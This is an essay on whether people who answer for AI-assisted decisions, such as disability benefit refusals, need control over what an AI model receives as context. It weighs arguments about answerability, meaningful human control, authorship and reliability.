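# Does Accountability for High-Stakes Decisions Require Human Control over the Context of AI Reasoning?

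## What the context of AI reasoning is and what accountability demands

An AI language model draws on its training and on the material it receives for the task at hand, which engineers call the context. The context includes instructions, case documents, search results, stored notes and whatever the model's software tools return. Judges, doctors and officials now use such models to prepare decisions they must answer for, while a growing share of the context comes from software, vendors or the model's own searches. People disagree about whether anyone can properly answer for a decision without controlling the context behind it.

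Suppose a woman with a back injury applies to the US Social Security Administration (SSA) for disability insurance and signs a form that lets the agency request her medical records. Agency software queries hospitals, and those on the network send her records within minutes, as TechTarget's *How EHR sharing speeds up disability applications for patients* describes. A language model condenses her file from several hundred pages to two. The summary omits a physiotherapist's letter about how long she can sit at a desk. An official reads the summary and refuses the claim.

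The claimant is imaginary and her case is a composite, but most of its elements exist. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims* (Robles, 2026) quotes an agency official saying that complete records now arrive "within seconds or minutes". The agency's inventory of AI tools (SSA, 2024) lists Insight, software that analyses the text of disability decisions and alerts adjudicators to possible quality problems. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a federal investment of about $2 million in similar support. *Aviva rolls out AI for critical illness cover* (Murray-West, 2026) describes a close parallel to the summary in British insurance. Aviva uses generative AI to cut doctors' reports, some of them over 90 pages long, to short summaries without the "irrelevant details",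 and an underwriter reads the summary before deciding.

### The parts of a context

Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 1,400 papers and gave the context a compact notation:

C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Each c is one component. Other functions find, filter and format the components, and the assembly function A then joins them into the model's input. The survey lists six kinds of component, and the table shows how they apply to the disability claim.

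| Component | In the disability claim | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Summarise the medical evidence and leave out irrelevant detail" | The vendor or the agency, in a system prompt: standing instructions that the official often cannot see |
| Knowledge | The woman's records, and any guidance on back injuries | Search software, through retrieval: it searches a collection and places some of what it finds in the context |
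| Tools | Descriptions of functions the model can call, such as a search of job requirements | The developers of the harness, the software that assembles the context and connects the model to files and tools |
| Memory | Notes from earlier work on the claim | The harness, or the model itself |
| State | The stage the claim has reached | The harness |
| Query | "Summarise this file" | The official |

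So the official, who will sign the refusal, wrote three words of it.

In the survey's formula for a language model, the probability of each word in the answer depends on the model's trained parameters, the words it has already produced, and the context, C. The parameters presumably hold nothing about this woman, so if the physiotherapist's letter never enters C, it cannot affect the summary. But the model may also receive the letter in C and leave it out of its two-page summary. The two failures look the same to the official. Control over the context helps only with the first, so somebody has to check the output to catch the second. The second is fairly common. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that doctors in a Stanford hospital pilot flagged omissions in 25 per cent of the AI summaries they assessed and invented content in 2 per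 cent, though they judged 88 per cent to have no potential for harm.

A model accepts only a limited amount of input, which Mei and colleagues write as |C| ≤ Lmax, so something usually has to be left out. They treat the choice of what to include as an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to find the functions that maximise the expected quality of the output, as measured against an ideal answer. That objective does not depend on who ran the functions or whether anybody could defend the selection afterwards. This is not a fault in a survey of engineering methods, but it means that a context can be excellent by the engineer's measure even if no official can explain it.

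The harness also has to assemble the context again for each request. A model on its own "remembers nothing between requests", writes Jacob Taylor, a fellow at the Brookings Institution think tank, in *How to use generative AI without losing your mind*. If the official asks a follow-up question the next morning, the harness must reload the instructions, the records and the earlier conversation, or replace the earlier material with a shorter summary (engineers call this compaction). Each answer therefore has its own C, and today's may differ from yesterday's. Taylor points out that in products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai, the vendor decides how the harness assembles the context and where that context accumulates. In agents, which are AI systems that choose some of their own searches and actions, the model does part of the assembly.

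### Three arrangements

One way to keep people in charge is case-by-case control, in which a person chooses or approves the material that enters the context for each decision. The official would go through the woman's file and mark what the model should summarise, but would then have read most of the file, which removes much of the reason for a summary. Public agencies sometimes ask for a weaker version. In the UK, software labels the letters that benefit claimants send in. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a transparency record from the Department for Work and Pensions, states that staff handling a claim should still assess each document case by case, but this gives them no say over what the software receives.

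Under control by rule, people decide in advance which sources must, may or must not enter the context, and software applies the rules to every case. The SSA might require the context to include any letter from a treating clinician in the past two years and exclude anything from social media. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* describes an example already in use in Britain. When someone applies for Employment and Support Allowance, an AI tool matches the health condition on the form to the closest entry in a central list. The department gives the tool only the condition, without personal details. Restricting the input does not guarantee that the tool is accurate. Its first version compared spellings and was right 35 per cent of the time; the department says the later version is right 87 per cent of the time.

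An agency could also let software choose everything and just keep a context record, which is a stored copy of what the model received for the decision, with the source and order of the material and the version of the model. The SSA has something like this for a staff chatbot, whose administrators can view all the logged content, according to Government Executive (2025). The agency's public inventory on SSA's *Super intelligence at Social Security* covers its current and planned uses of AI, but it would not show which of the woman's records reached the model. Some laws now require logs of certain AI systems, though a log can hold much less than a full context record.

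An agency can combine these arrangements, and a sensible one that relied on rules would probably also keep a record. Accountability might require a person to approve the context of every decision, or it might require only good rules or a complete record. It might also require none of these, provided that the results are accurate and a competent person reviews them. The Department for Work and Pensions relies partly on review for its matching tool, and trains staff to check the match instead of simply accepting it.

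### What accountability consists of

The answer depends on what accountability means, and writers on AI use the word for everything from good record-keeping to moral justification in general. In *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, Lechterman (2021) finds that these uses have a common core, in which one agent accounts to another for some state of affairs, by some standard. He adds that this works only if the parties agree on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standard, and if the one who owes the account is able to give it.

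For the disability claim, accountability requires four things. A named person has to answer for the refusal. That person has to be able to give reasons for it (answerability). The claimant has to be able to challenge the refusal and the material it rests on (contestability). Finally, there have to be consequences if the account falls short, such as a reversal or a reprimand.

These do not always occur together. The official's name is on the refusal, and her supervisor can discipline her for it. Lechterman, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, notes that people can be accountable for things they are not themselves responsible for, such as what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. So there is someone to blame. But when the woman asks why the physiotherapist's letter counted for nothing, the official can explain only how she got from the two pages to a refusal. She has no reason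 to give about the letter, because she did not know it existed.

The official could open the file now, read the letter and explain why it would have made no difference. She may well be right, but she would be justifying the result with a reason she found afterwards. That will be good enough for someone who cares mainly about correct decisions, but not for someone who thinks the woman was owed a judgement on her evidence when the decision was made.

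Files also had gaps before language models. TechTarget reports that Temple Health, a hospital system in Philadelphia, says patients who submit their own materials are likely to omit necessary information, and officials decided on those files for decades. Lechterman makes a similar point about the "problem of many hands", where so many people and systems contribute to an outcome that nobody can trace who did what. He thinks AI may worsen the problem, but that almost every product of a modern economy has it. Better records would sometimes solve it, though some outcomes involve too many overlapping contributions for any record to help.

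What accountability requires also depends on who is asking for it. Lechterman borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron between agent accountability, which someone owes to the principal who delegated the task, and forensic accountability, which concerns wrongdoing and the people it harms. A log that only administrators can open is useful to the agency as principal, but it doesn't help the woman until someone shows her what it contains.

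### Whose control, and at what level

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is never simply present or absent, which would also apply to human control over the context of AI reasoning. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It exists at different levels, so someone may lose it at a low level and keep it at a higher one. It is also always relative to somebody, so one party may have control while another has lost it in the same situation.

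In the disability case, the official does not control which pages the model receives. Her agency may control this indirectly, if it wrote the retrieval rules and can change them when they produce bad summaries. Legislators control what counts as a disability, and the vendor's staff control the system prompt. Because people wrote every piece of the software, a requirement for human control alone would always be met in a weak sense. A meaningful requirement must place control with the person who answers for the decision, or with someone whom that person or the claimant can hold to account.

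The definition also excludes an official who clicks "approve all" on 300 pages, because she formally exercises case-by-case control without reliably achieving anything by it. Taylor and Krishna (2026), in *Context-maxxing*, define control in a way closer to the subject, as the capacity to shape the informational environment in which people think with AI, including what information is stored, how it is represented and who has access to it. They are concerned with users' own powers of thought, and they present the benefits of user control as a claim that still needs testing. But their definition also applies to public decisions, and under it the official who typed "Summarise this file" had very little control.

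### Four questions for comparing domains

Lechterman argues for a standard that varies with factors such as the stakes, the degree of human oversight and whether people submit to the decision voluntarily, rather than a single set of rules for all AI. Four narrower questions help show where control over the context matters most, and they can be answered first for the disability claim.

US law determines in part what material a disability benefits decision may rest on. Every state office applies the same policy, according to the slides in National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026), and federal regulations require objective medical evidence from an acceptable medical source, such as a licensed doctor, to establish an impairment. Where such rules exist, an agency can build them into its software, and outsiders can check the software against them. However, the rules cover what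 can prove an impairment, not which pages a summary should include.

The SSA's practice suggests that decision-makers owe reasons to the people affected, because it gives reasons even to claimants who win. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports that in October 2026 the SSA began issuing a shorter notice for some fully favourable hearing decisions, which still includes the reason for finding the claimant disabled, and that a more detailed worksheet is available on request. A claimant who has lost needs the reasons more, since she must decide whether to appeal and on what ground.

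A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, but an official who refuses a disability claim may never learn whether the refusal was, because no later event settles whether the claimant could have held a job in the month she applied. Appeals are the nearest substitute. Nearly half of the refusals that claimants appeal later become approvals, according to a report on the SSA and AI that Government Executive cites. That figure is weak evidence of the overall error rate, because only some claimants appeal and the appeal is itself another judgement, possibly based on a fuller file. Where outcomes are this uninformative, it is hard to establish that an AI summary is accurate enough to trust, so it matters more whether the official can give reasons.

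Accountability depends on whether the person affected can challenge an error and whether anyone can undo it. An appeal can get the woman her money, but it cannot undo the months she spent without it. In *Social Security Benefits*, the UK minister Western (2026) told Parliament that claimants learn when an automated decision may have been made in their case and how to ask for a human to review it. This may not cover someone whose claim an official refused after reading an AI summary, because a human already made that decision. The SSA has a procedure that deals more directly with the context. According to El Cronista's *Social Security changes starting in September 2026*, when new evidence enters a case after a hearing, the claimant receives a "proffer letter" and can respond before the decision. On that description, the woman would get no letter about a summary of records already in her file,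 because it adds no new evidence.

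## The case that accountability requires human control over the context

The official who refused the disability claim could not say why the physiotherapist's letter counted for nothing, because she had seen only a summary that omitted it. The case for human control over the context starts from failures like hers and runs as follows:

1. Whoever answers for a decision must be able to give the reasons for it.
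2. An AI system's context limits the reasons available to it.
3. A person who did not shape the context cannot vouch that the system considered the right matters.
4. So that person cannot fully answer for a decision that rests on the system's work.

This argument is a reconstruction from philosophers, lawyers and policy researchers who wrote for different purposes, and some of them would not go as far as its conclusion. It also assumes that giving reasons for a decision includes being able to say that the decision took account of the relevant evidence. Without that assumption, the official's ignorance would not matter, because she might have a perfectly good reason for the refusal, such as a scan that shows little damage, and still be unable to vouch that nothing important was missing. The assumption seems right for a disability claim, since people send in evidence so that somebody will weigh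 it, but wrong for an application that arrived after the deadline, where one fact settles the matter.

The argument depends mainly on the claim about vouching. Few people deny that accountability involves giving reasons, and the model depends on its context because of how the software works. But people often vouch for things they did not shape. An auditor signs accounts that someone else prepared, and ministers rely on files their staff put together. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why the official must control the context when checking it might be enough.

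### Giving reasons

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes three senses of "responsible" using the example of Herbert, an HR executive who rejects a job applicant, April. Herbert may be accountable, which Kozlovski uses only to mean open to blame or sanction. He may be answerable, meaning that he is in a position to explain or justify the rejection. Or the rejection may be attributable to him, meaning that it reflects his values.

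Now suppose Herbert rejected April on a hiring system's recommendation. The system was biased against Black women, but it was accredited and he had good reason to trust it. Baum and colleagues, whose version of the case Kozlovski discusses, argue that Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination, because he did not know enough about what he was doing.

If ignorance excuses Herbert, it presumably also excuses the disability official, and then nobody is to blame for refusing the woman. The agency might discipline the official anyway, for overlooking a letter that the summary gave her no reason to look for. Neither result looks much like accountability, which is probably the main reason people find the argument persuasive.

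The official cannot fix this by asking the model why it ignored the letter. If the letter never entered the context, the model has no information about it. Even if the letter was there, the model's answer may be untrue. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model will explain itself plausibly but that the explanation has "no necessary connection with the truth".

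### Who decides what the model receives

*Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026), a paper on how companies should build agents, concludes that "whoever controls the agent's context controls its behavior". In an ordinary chat, the user decides what to include and what to rephrase. When a vendor sells an agent, the chat window looks the same, but the vendor decides which data the model receives at each step and how to compress the history. A company that builds its own agent makes these decisions itself. An agent may work through 20 to 50 steps, and as its context fills with intermediate results and tool logs, the wording of the original request matters less and less. Vishnyakova somewhat overstates the point, since a model can overlook material in its context.

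Taylor and Krishna make a similar point about software, writing that "whoever controls the harness controls the context." They want to protect what they call cognitive agency, people's capacity to think and act with AI in ways that support control, efficacy and mastery. They recommend open-source harnesses such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memory in plain-text files that the user can read, edit and take to another model. The user then decides which files and earlier exchanges go into each request.

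They come closest to the argument about accountability when they discuss verification. They argue that people can check AI outputs more credibly if they can inspect and govern the process that produced those outputs. This might explain why the official needs more than a chance to review the result. Someone who chose the sources has some idea of what the answer should contain, and so may notice when part of it is missing.

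However, Taylor and Krishna do not test this, and their evidence is about users' thinking and work rather than public accountability. They cite experiments in which people who had used chatbots later retained less knowledge or performed worse on their own, and one in which structured prompting improved critical reasoning. These studies, they acknowledge, used ordinary chat interfaces, not the harnesses they recommend. Taylor and Krishna also describe their own two installations at Brookings, which each took 20 to 25 hours to set up and cost about $600 in model fees, but they do not present them as a controlled experiment. They call for comparisons of the same tasks under different harnesses, and describe any effects on whole organisations or societies as speculative. The paper does not discuss accountability in courts, health care or environmental decisions.

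A person may choose very little even when he owns the harness. In Taylor's own installation, an orchestrating agent called the "Chief Context Officer" passes research and drafting to other agents. Taylor controls the templates, files and permissions, and the software does the rest. This is much closer to control by rule than to case-by-case control.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have a more exact account of what human control requires. It came out of the debate about autonomous weapons, where many people wanted a human "in the loop" but could see that someone who merely watches a fast machine has very little control over it. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for "meaningful human control."

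The tracking condition, which Kozlovski quotes, requires that a system respond to the "human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and that people be able to verify that it does. "Moral reasons" here include people's goals, plans and norms. The system has to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other and act on the result. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and appreciate their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. That person needs suitable training, and the technology has to make it feasible for them to act, so an organisation cannot satisfy the condition just by picking someone to take the blame.

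The physiotherapist's letter is a reason to think that the woman cannot do a desk job. If the search software misses it, the model cannot respond to it, however well it reasons from everything else. The model alone would then seem to fail the tracking condition, but the framework counts the people and procedures around the software as part of the system. An agency could still satisfy the condition if officials routinely opened the file or if claimants could point out what the summary had missed. Tracking requires the letter to make a difference somewhere before the decision, and control over the context is only one way to achieve that. Tracing is even less strict about who has control, because the person who understands the system could be the manager who commissioned it.

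Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons do not always favour a single choice. A two-page summary might have room for the physiotherapist's letter or a surgeon's note about recovery, but not both, and there may be no fact that makes either the better choice. A system could then respond to every relevant reason and still have to pick. It would be odd if nobody had to answer for how it picks, but we cannot determine who should from tracking alone.

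Scott Robbins, a philosopher of technology, puts more emphasis on what people know. In *AI and the Path to Envelopment* (2020), he argued that we can use an AI system responsibly without understanding its internal reasoning, as long as we know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries. We can then confine it to conditions in which it does its job without causing harm. This is easy enough for a system like the British benefits tool, which receives only the name of a health condition. It is much harder for an agent that runs its own searches, because nobody can list its inputs beforehand. Robbins's proposal therefore supports restricting what may enter the context, but not requiring a person to approve each document.

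Rules of this kind depend on someone knowing in advance what will matter. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, considers it highly improbable that a designer could know all the relevant details. He recommends making a system open to challenge throughout its life, so that people with different ideas about what is relevant can get it changed. A rule that admitted letters from "treating doctors" would exclude the physiotherapist's letter, perhaps because its writers were thinking of illnesses rather than back problems. The woman would see the mistake at once if someone told her about the rule.

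Kuilman also doubts that tracing can rest only on who caused an outcome and who knew about it, since some harms come from things nobody foresaw. He thinks it also needs normative conditions, meaning standards for who ought to answer. If he is right, a person could owe the woman an account of the context without having controlled it or known what was in it, perhaps for having chosen to deploy the system. That would weaken the link between control and accountability on which the argument depends.

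### The reviewer at the end of the chain

Lawyers who write about regulation connect accountability to control more firmly. Reed and colleagues, whose research had funding from Microsoft, cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control at the same time. The official can reject any summary but does not know what it lacks, while the vendor knows what the system prompt tells the model to leave out but knows nothing about the woman and has no say over her claim. Either could have prevented the mistake if they had also had the other's knowledge and power.

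This is the best argument that checking might not be enough. If the official learned from a log that the letter had never reached the model, she might still be unable to add it and run the summary again. The ability to add documents would also be nearly useless to her if she did not know which ones the software had already selected.

Reed and colleagues explain why knowledge and control are often held by different organisations. One organisation trains the model, others adapt it, and another uses it, sometimes to make decisions about people who had no part in any of this. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential. They may also be unaware of a risk they have created, or the risk may appear only when their products interact. Reed and colleagues favour keeping the regulated organisation primarily responsible while also assigning responsibility to suppliers, according to what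 each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. So they do not conclude from the knowledge-and-control condition that the person who signs should bear all the responsibility.

They also make an exception for systems that only analyse and present information. In their view, the autonomy of such a system leaves regulatory responsibility unchanged, because a human makes the final decision. The organisation only has to use training and sensible procedures to stop its staff rubber-stamping the AI's suggestions. A summary of a disability file would fall under this exception.

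Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, is more suspicious of the human who makes the final decision. He argues that this person often enters only at the end of the process, to review outputs that earlier choices about objectives and data have already shaped. He uses "oversight fallacy" to mean attaching accountability to the visible outcome when the real discretion lies in those earlier choices.

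His main example is an imaginary city that buys a platform to coordinate its services and later lets it set its own intermediate objectives. The platform sends more police to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra patrols record more incidents, which go back into the system as data. An official who reviewed one week's patrol plan would find that it fitted the evidence, because that evidence came partly from earlier plans. Since the city is invented, the example shows how review could fail, but not how often it does or how well real reviewers perform, which would need separate evidence.

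But Santoro makes an exception for older tools that flagged risks, ranked options or summarised case files. He thinks a human reviewer preserved accountability there, because the official's judgement remained separate and identifiable. Like Reed and colleagues, he seems to concede too much. An official who reads a two-page summary does make a separate and identifiable judgement, but only about those two pages. Software chose what went into them, and if it left out a letter, she cannot learn of it from the summary, however carefully she reads.

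For newer systems, Santoro proposes guardrails, meaning limits that an authority sets before deploying a system. Some govern data, for example by requiring documentation of its origin and restricting sensitive characteristics or proxies for them. Others set thresholds at which a person must review the output. He wants elected politicians to authorise the trade-offs and administrators to handle data and monitoring. Both groups would exercise control through rules and would not normally see individual cases.

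### Authorship

*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives the most detailed account of what the official lacks. Walton's example is a recruiter who uses an AI ranking of job applicants. The system predicts which applicants will be "high performers", as defined by the vendor's choices and the firm's old hiring records. The recruiter can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who decided. Walton thinks she could satisfy both tracking and tracing, at least on a natural reading. Yet nobody considered whether "high performer", defined this way, was the right thing to look for in this job. He argues that the decision lacked authorship, meaning answerable judgement over the aims and standards on which a decision depends.

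Walton requires such judgement at five points. Someone has to decide what the system is for and what counts as a good output. Someone then has to verify each output, accept it as a basis for action and stand behind the final form. People can settle the aims and standards once, long before the decision, but they have to do the rest every time. He also distinguishes between adopting a standard and merely buying one. A doctor who uses AI to draft a clinical note works to standards that her profession set and that she accepted when she entered it, whereas the recruiter's firm bought a tool that happened to contain a definition of merit.

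In the disability case, the standard is hidden in the instruction to leave out irrelevant detail. If nobody at the agency decided what counts as irrelevant, then on Walton's view nobody authored the omission, although the agency could still blame plenty of people for it. He expects it to blame a junior person close to the decision, who is the easiest to replace. That sounds plausible, but he offers an argument for it but no data.

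A defender of tracking might reply that a system built on a bad definition of merit fails to respond to the right reasons, so it is already unacceptable under the older framework. Walton answers that a standard can be correct even though nobody chose it. An operator may accept software's ranking of support tickets, based on a definition that nobody disputes, without having decided how good a prediction must be before she acts on it. He thinks something is missing even then. People who care mainly about correct decisions will disagree, and I doubt the example would change their minds.

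Authorship also differs from control over the context. Whoever writes an instruction or policy document in the context can author the standard it contains. But a model also has tendencies from its training, for instance about what usually matters in a medical record, and nobody can author those by selecting documents. Authorship doesn't always require control over the context either. Walton's doctor can correct the draft note without any say over what the model received, because she was in the room with the patient. The disability official, who never met the physiotherapist, can discover the omission only by going back to the file. The less a decision-maker knows independently of the AI's output, the more she depends on somebody having chosen its context well.

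### How much control the argument establishes

Suppose the SSA required the software to include in the context every letter from a treating clinician in the past two years, and the software did so reliably. The official would not have selected the material herself, but she could tell the woman what the model had received and why. If the software had excluded the letter because it was three years old, the official could say so, and the woman could reply that her back had not improved since. The official would be giving the reason that operated when she made the decision, not one she found afterwards. She would still have to check that the summary represented the material fairly. But for every situation the SSA foresaw when it wrote the rule, control by rule seems to give her what the argument requires.

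The argument shows that accountability requires case-by-case control only if we add that the agency owes each claimant a person's judgement about what is relevant in her case. Many people would accept that for a criminal trial but not for a parking permit. Even where they accept it, approving every context may be impractical. An agent that takes 50 steps may have 50 different contexts, and an official who had to approve them all would soon do so without reading them. Letting a person add material that the rules have missed is more realistic, as Kuilman's case for contestation suggests. The claimant is often the best person to do this because she knows about evidence such as the physiotherapist's letter.

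The person with control could also be someone other than the official. If the argument is sound, someone who did not shape the context cannot fully answer for the decision, but someone else may be able to. Tracing requires only one suitable person, and Walton allows different people, or an institution, to author different parts of a decision as long as others can reconstruct who did what. The official could explain the refusal, and the agency's medical staff could explain what the model received.

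An account in two parts works only if the woman can get both parts. If the medical staff wrote the rule about clinicians' letters, the official can refer her to it, and she can argue on appeal that two years is too short for a back injury. But the rule may instead be in a vendor's confidential system prompt. The official then owes her an explanation but cannot give it, and the vendor, which controls the context, has no obligation to provide it.

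## The case that accuracy and oversight are enough

Suppose the agency tested officials on old files and found that those who used the AI summaries decided more claims correctly than those who read everything. A supervisor can overturn any refusal, and a claimant can appeal. On one view, the woman with the back injury has received everything she is entitled to, even though the official chose nothing in the AI's context and the vendor keeps its system prompt secret. People who hold this view agree that whoever answers for a decision must be able to defend it, but they think that person can do so by showing how well the process works, without having shaped the context.

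Most of the arguments for this view come from debates about opaque algorithms, robot judges and ministers' files. They must be adapted somewhat before they apply to the material a language model receives.

### Reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. The philosopher Alex John London drew on this history in 2019 to argue that medicine should not hold AI to a standard of explanation that doctors themselves often fail to meet. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes London's conclusion that putting explanation ahead of accuracy can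 harm patients "whose diseases go undiagnosed". But London also wanted regulators to limit each system to tasks it had been tested on, and hospitals to keep checking it after buying it.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory of why such trust is reasonable, which they call computational reliabilism. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Staff may believe that a dose is right because dose-AI is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for its reliability can include checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, its record in use, and the judgement of experts. The formal claim compares two probabilities:

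P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy, given that earlier ones were right by luck)

This modest claim gives staff a reason to believe dose-AI, but it does not specify how reliable the system has to be before they give a patient the dose.

The theory does not require a person to choose the inputs. If the agency has shown that its search software and its model together produce good summaries, it seems the official may believe the next summary. However, a test covers the system only as it was when tested. If the vendor later rewrites the system prompt, or the search software starts to rank documents differently, the agency has evidence about a system it no longer uses.

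An algorithm can also become less accurate when the world changes. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine an algorithm that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory shuts five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep overestimating the severity of these patients' cancers, and some may have unnecessary surgery. They argue that only randomised trials would reveal the mistake.

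A high average accuracy can also hide a pattern in the errors. Suppose 980 of 1,000 test summaries contain everything that matters, and the other 20 all omit a letter from a physiotherapist. The official then has excellent grounds to trust the summaries in general, even when the one in front of her is missing such a letter. She cannot detect the omission unless she knows what is in the file.

Durán and Jongsma don't think reliability settles what anyone should do. When an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. So Durán and Jongsma want a doctor to deliberate about the result, but not to have to explain the algorithm. Doctors already answer for how they use MRI scanners whose workings they could not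 fully describe. Véliz and colleagues reply that the result may itself contain a value judgement. A recommended course of chemotherapy may rest on an assumption about how much pain a longer life is worth, which neither doctor nor patient can see. The instruction to leave out "irrelevant detail" may also contain a hidden value judgement.

Buijsman grants, for the sake of argument, that outcomes are what matter, but objects that we cannot predict them from the software's accuracy alone. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, and she may ignore good advice or accept bad advice. In one experiment he cites, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 53.9 per cent with advice that was right 86 per cent of the time, slightly below the 55.5 per cent scored by people without advice. An agency that tests only its summaries has therefore not shown that its officials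 decide better. Buijsman adds that agencies improve partly because people challenge their decisions, and that a claimant who accepts every fact in a summary can still dispute the reasoning if she knows what it was. He concedes that if an opaque system still produces better outcomes once these effects are counted, there is no argument from outcomes against it.

He would rather change what the AI does. He describes a health insurer whose software pays any claim that scores above a threshold and sends the rest to an employee, who evaluates them without AI. If the disability agency worked this way, software could approve the clearest claims, but an official would have to read the woman's file before refusing her. Accuracy would be enough for the approvals, which the claimant has no reason to contest, and a person could explain every refusal. The agency would no longer save time on difficult files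 by using summaries. The arrangement suits benefits better than decisions such as factory permits, where an approval may harm the neighbours.

### Judging the output

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, applies similar reasoning to courts, under the heading "Consider the Output, Not the Method". He proposes a competition in which a program and perhaps ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing who produced them. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average. For judges, the panel would assess how persuasive the opinions are, so an AI judge would have to give reasons as well as verdicts.

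Volokh presented this as a thought experiment about software that might never exist. Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, treats the replacement of judges by AI as certain and argues that textualists, who want judges to stick to the words of a law, should welcome it. He imagines a new country in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-sponsored model called Judge.AI applies them to the facts. But somebody or something has to supply those facts, and even a model that reads statutes better than any judge will decide cases wrongly if the case file is incomplete.

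Persuasion is a poor test of an opinion that omits evidence. An opinion that never mentions the physiotherapist's letter may persuade everyone who has not seen the letter, and the panel would have to read the whole file to notice the omission. Volokh partly avoids this problem by reserving persuasion for questions of law and its application, and he says that evaluating facts needs a different test. Most of the dispute over the disability claim is about facts, so the persuasion test would not apply to most of it.

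Persuasiveness may also become a worse guide to good judgement as persuasive writing becomes easier to produce. Re (2024) predicts in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that AI will make opinions more plentiful and often less deliberative, and will draw courts into a sort of arms race. Measuring a judge's accuracy directly is also difficult. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, an article in The Journal of Appellate Practice and Process, argues that there are ways to show that a machine makes legal decisions more accurately, but reports that some commentators consider such decisions too indeterminate for anyone to show this.

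Some people would object even if the AI judge won every competition. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes Ian Kerr of the University of Ottawa, who held that how a judge reaches a decision matters as much as the outcome. A blind test cannot address his objection, because it hides from the panel how each decision was reached.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked in 2020 whether people have a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* calls his analysis the most significant and systematic on the subject. He considered whether such a right could rest on accuracy, on people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, on the quality of the state's reasoning, or on harm to others, and found that none of these supports a general right. He would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. That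 right would entitle the woman to a good system but not obviously to a complete file, since a system can be well calibrated across all claimants and still have missed a letter in her case.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* defends the same standard and warns that individual appeals can increase the number of errors. If mainly wealthy parents contest their children's low but correct grades, human reviewers may wrongly raise some of them. The warning applies to any scheme that lets claimants add missing documents, because those with lawyers will probably add the most. The essay therefore recommends that reviewers look at the tool's overall performance as well as at single cases. This would help later claimants more than the woman whose letter went missing, because she needs somebody to reopen her claim.

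### The cost of human selection

Human control over the context does harm if people choose worse material than software would, or give too much weight to the wrong things. The best-known evidence comes from bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues studied about 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013, some of whom judges had released before trial and some of whom they had detained. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court from facts such as the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. The judges had more information, because they also saw the defendants and heard the lawyers.

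In a simulation, using the algorithm cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people jailed as under the judges' decisions. Alternatively, it could cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in failures to appear.

Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court, and the algorithm might release someone whom the judge detained for a good reason that was not in the data. Kleinberg and his colleagues therefore relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges releasing far more people than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until as many people were in jail as under a stricter judge, and compared the results with that judge's. This method needed outcomes only for people who had gone free, but it assumed that lenient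 and strict judges saw similar defendants. The gains also come from a simulation, and a real judge might ignore the algorithm.

In 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang reported on later research into judges who had an algorithm's recommendation. When the judges overrode it, 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. The judges who did better seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. Information that only the judge has can therefore improve decisions, but most judges in the study would have done better to ignore it.

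This is good evidence against letting each judge decide what matters in each case. It is much weaker evidence against human control over the context, because people still controlled the context by rule, choosing in advance the same set of facts for the bail algorithm to use in every case. The algorithm did not search for its own information, so its success is also weak evidence about agents that do.

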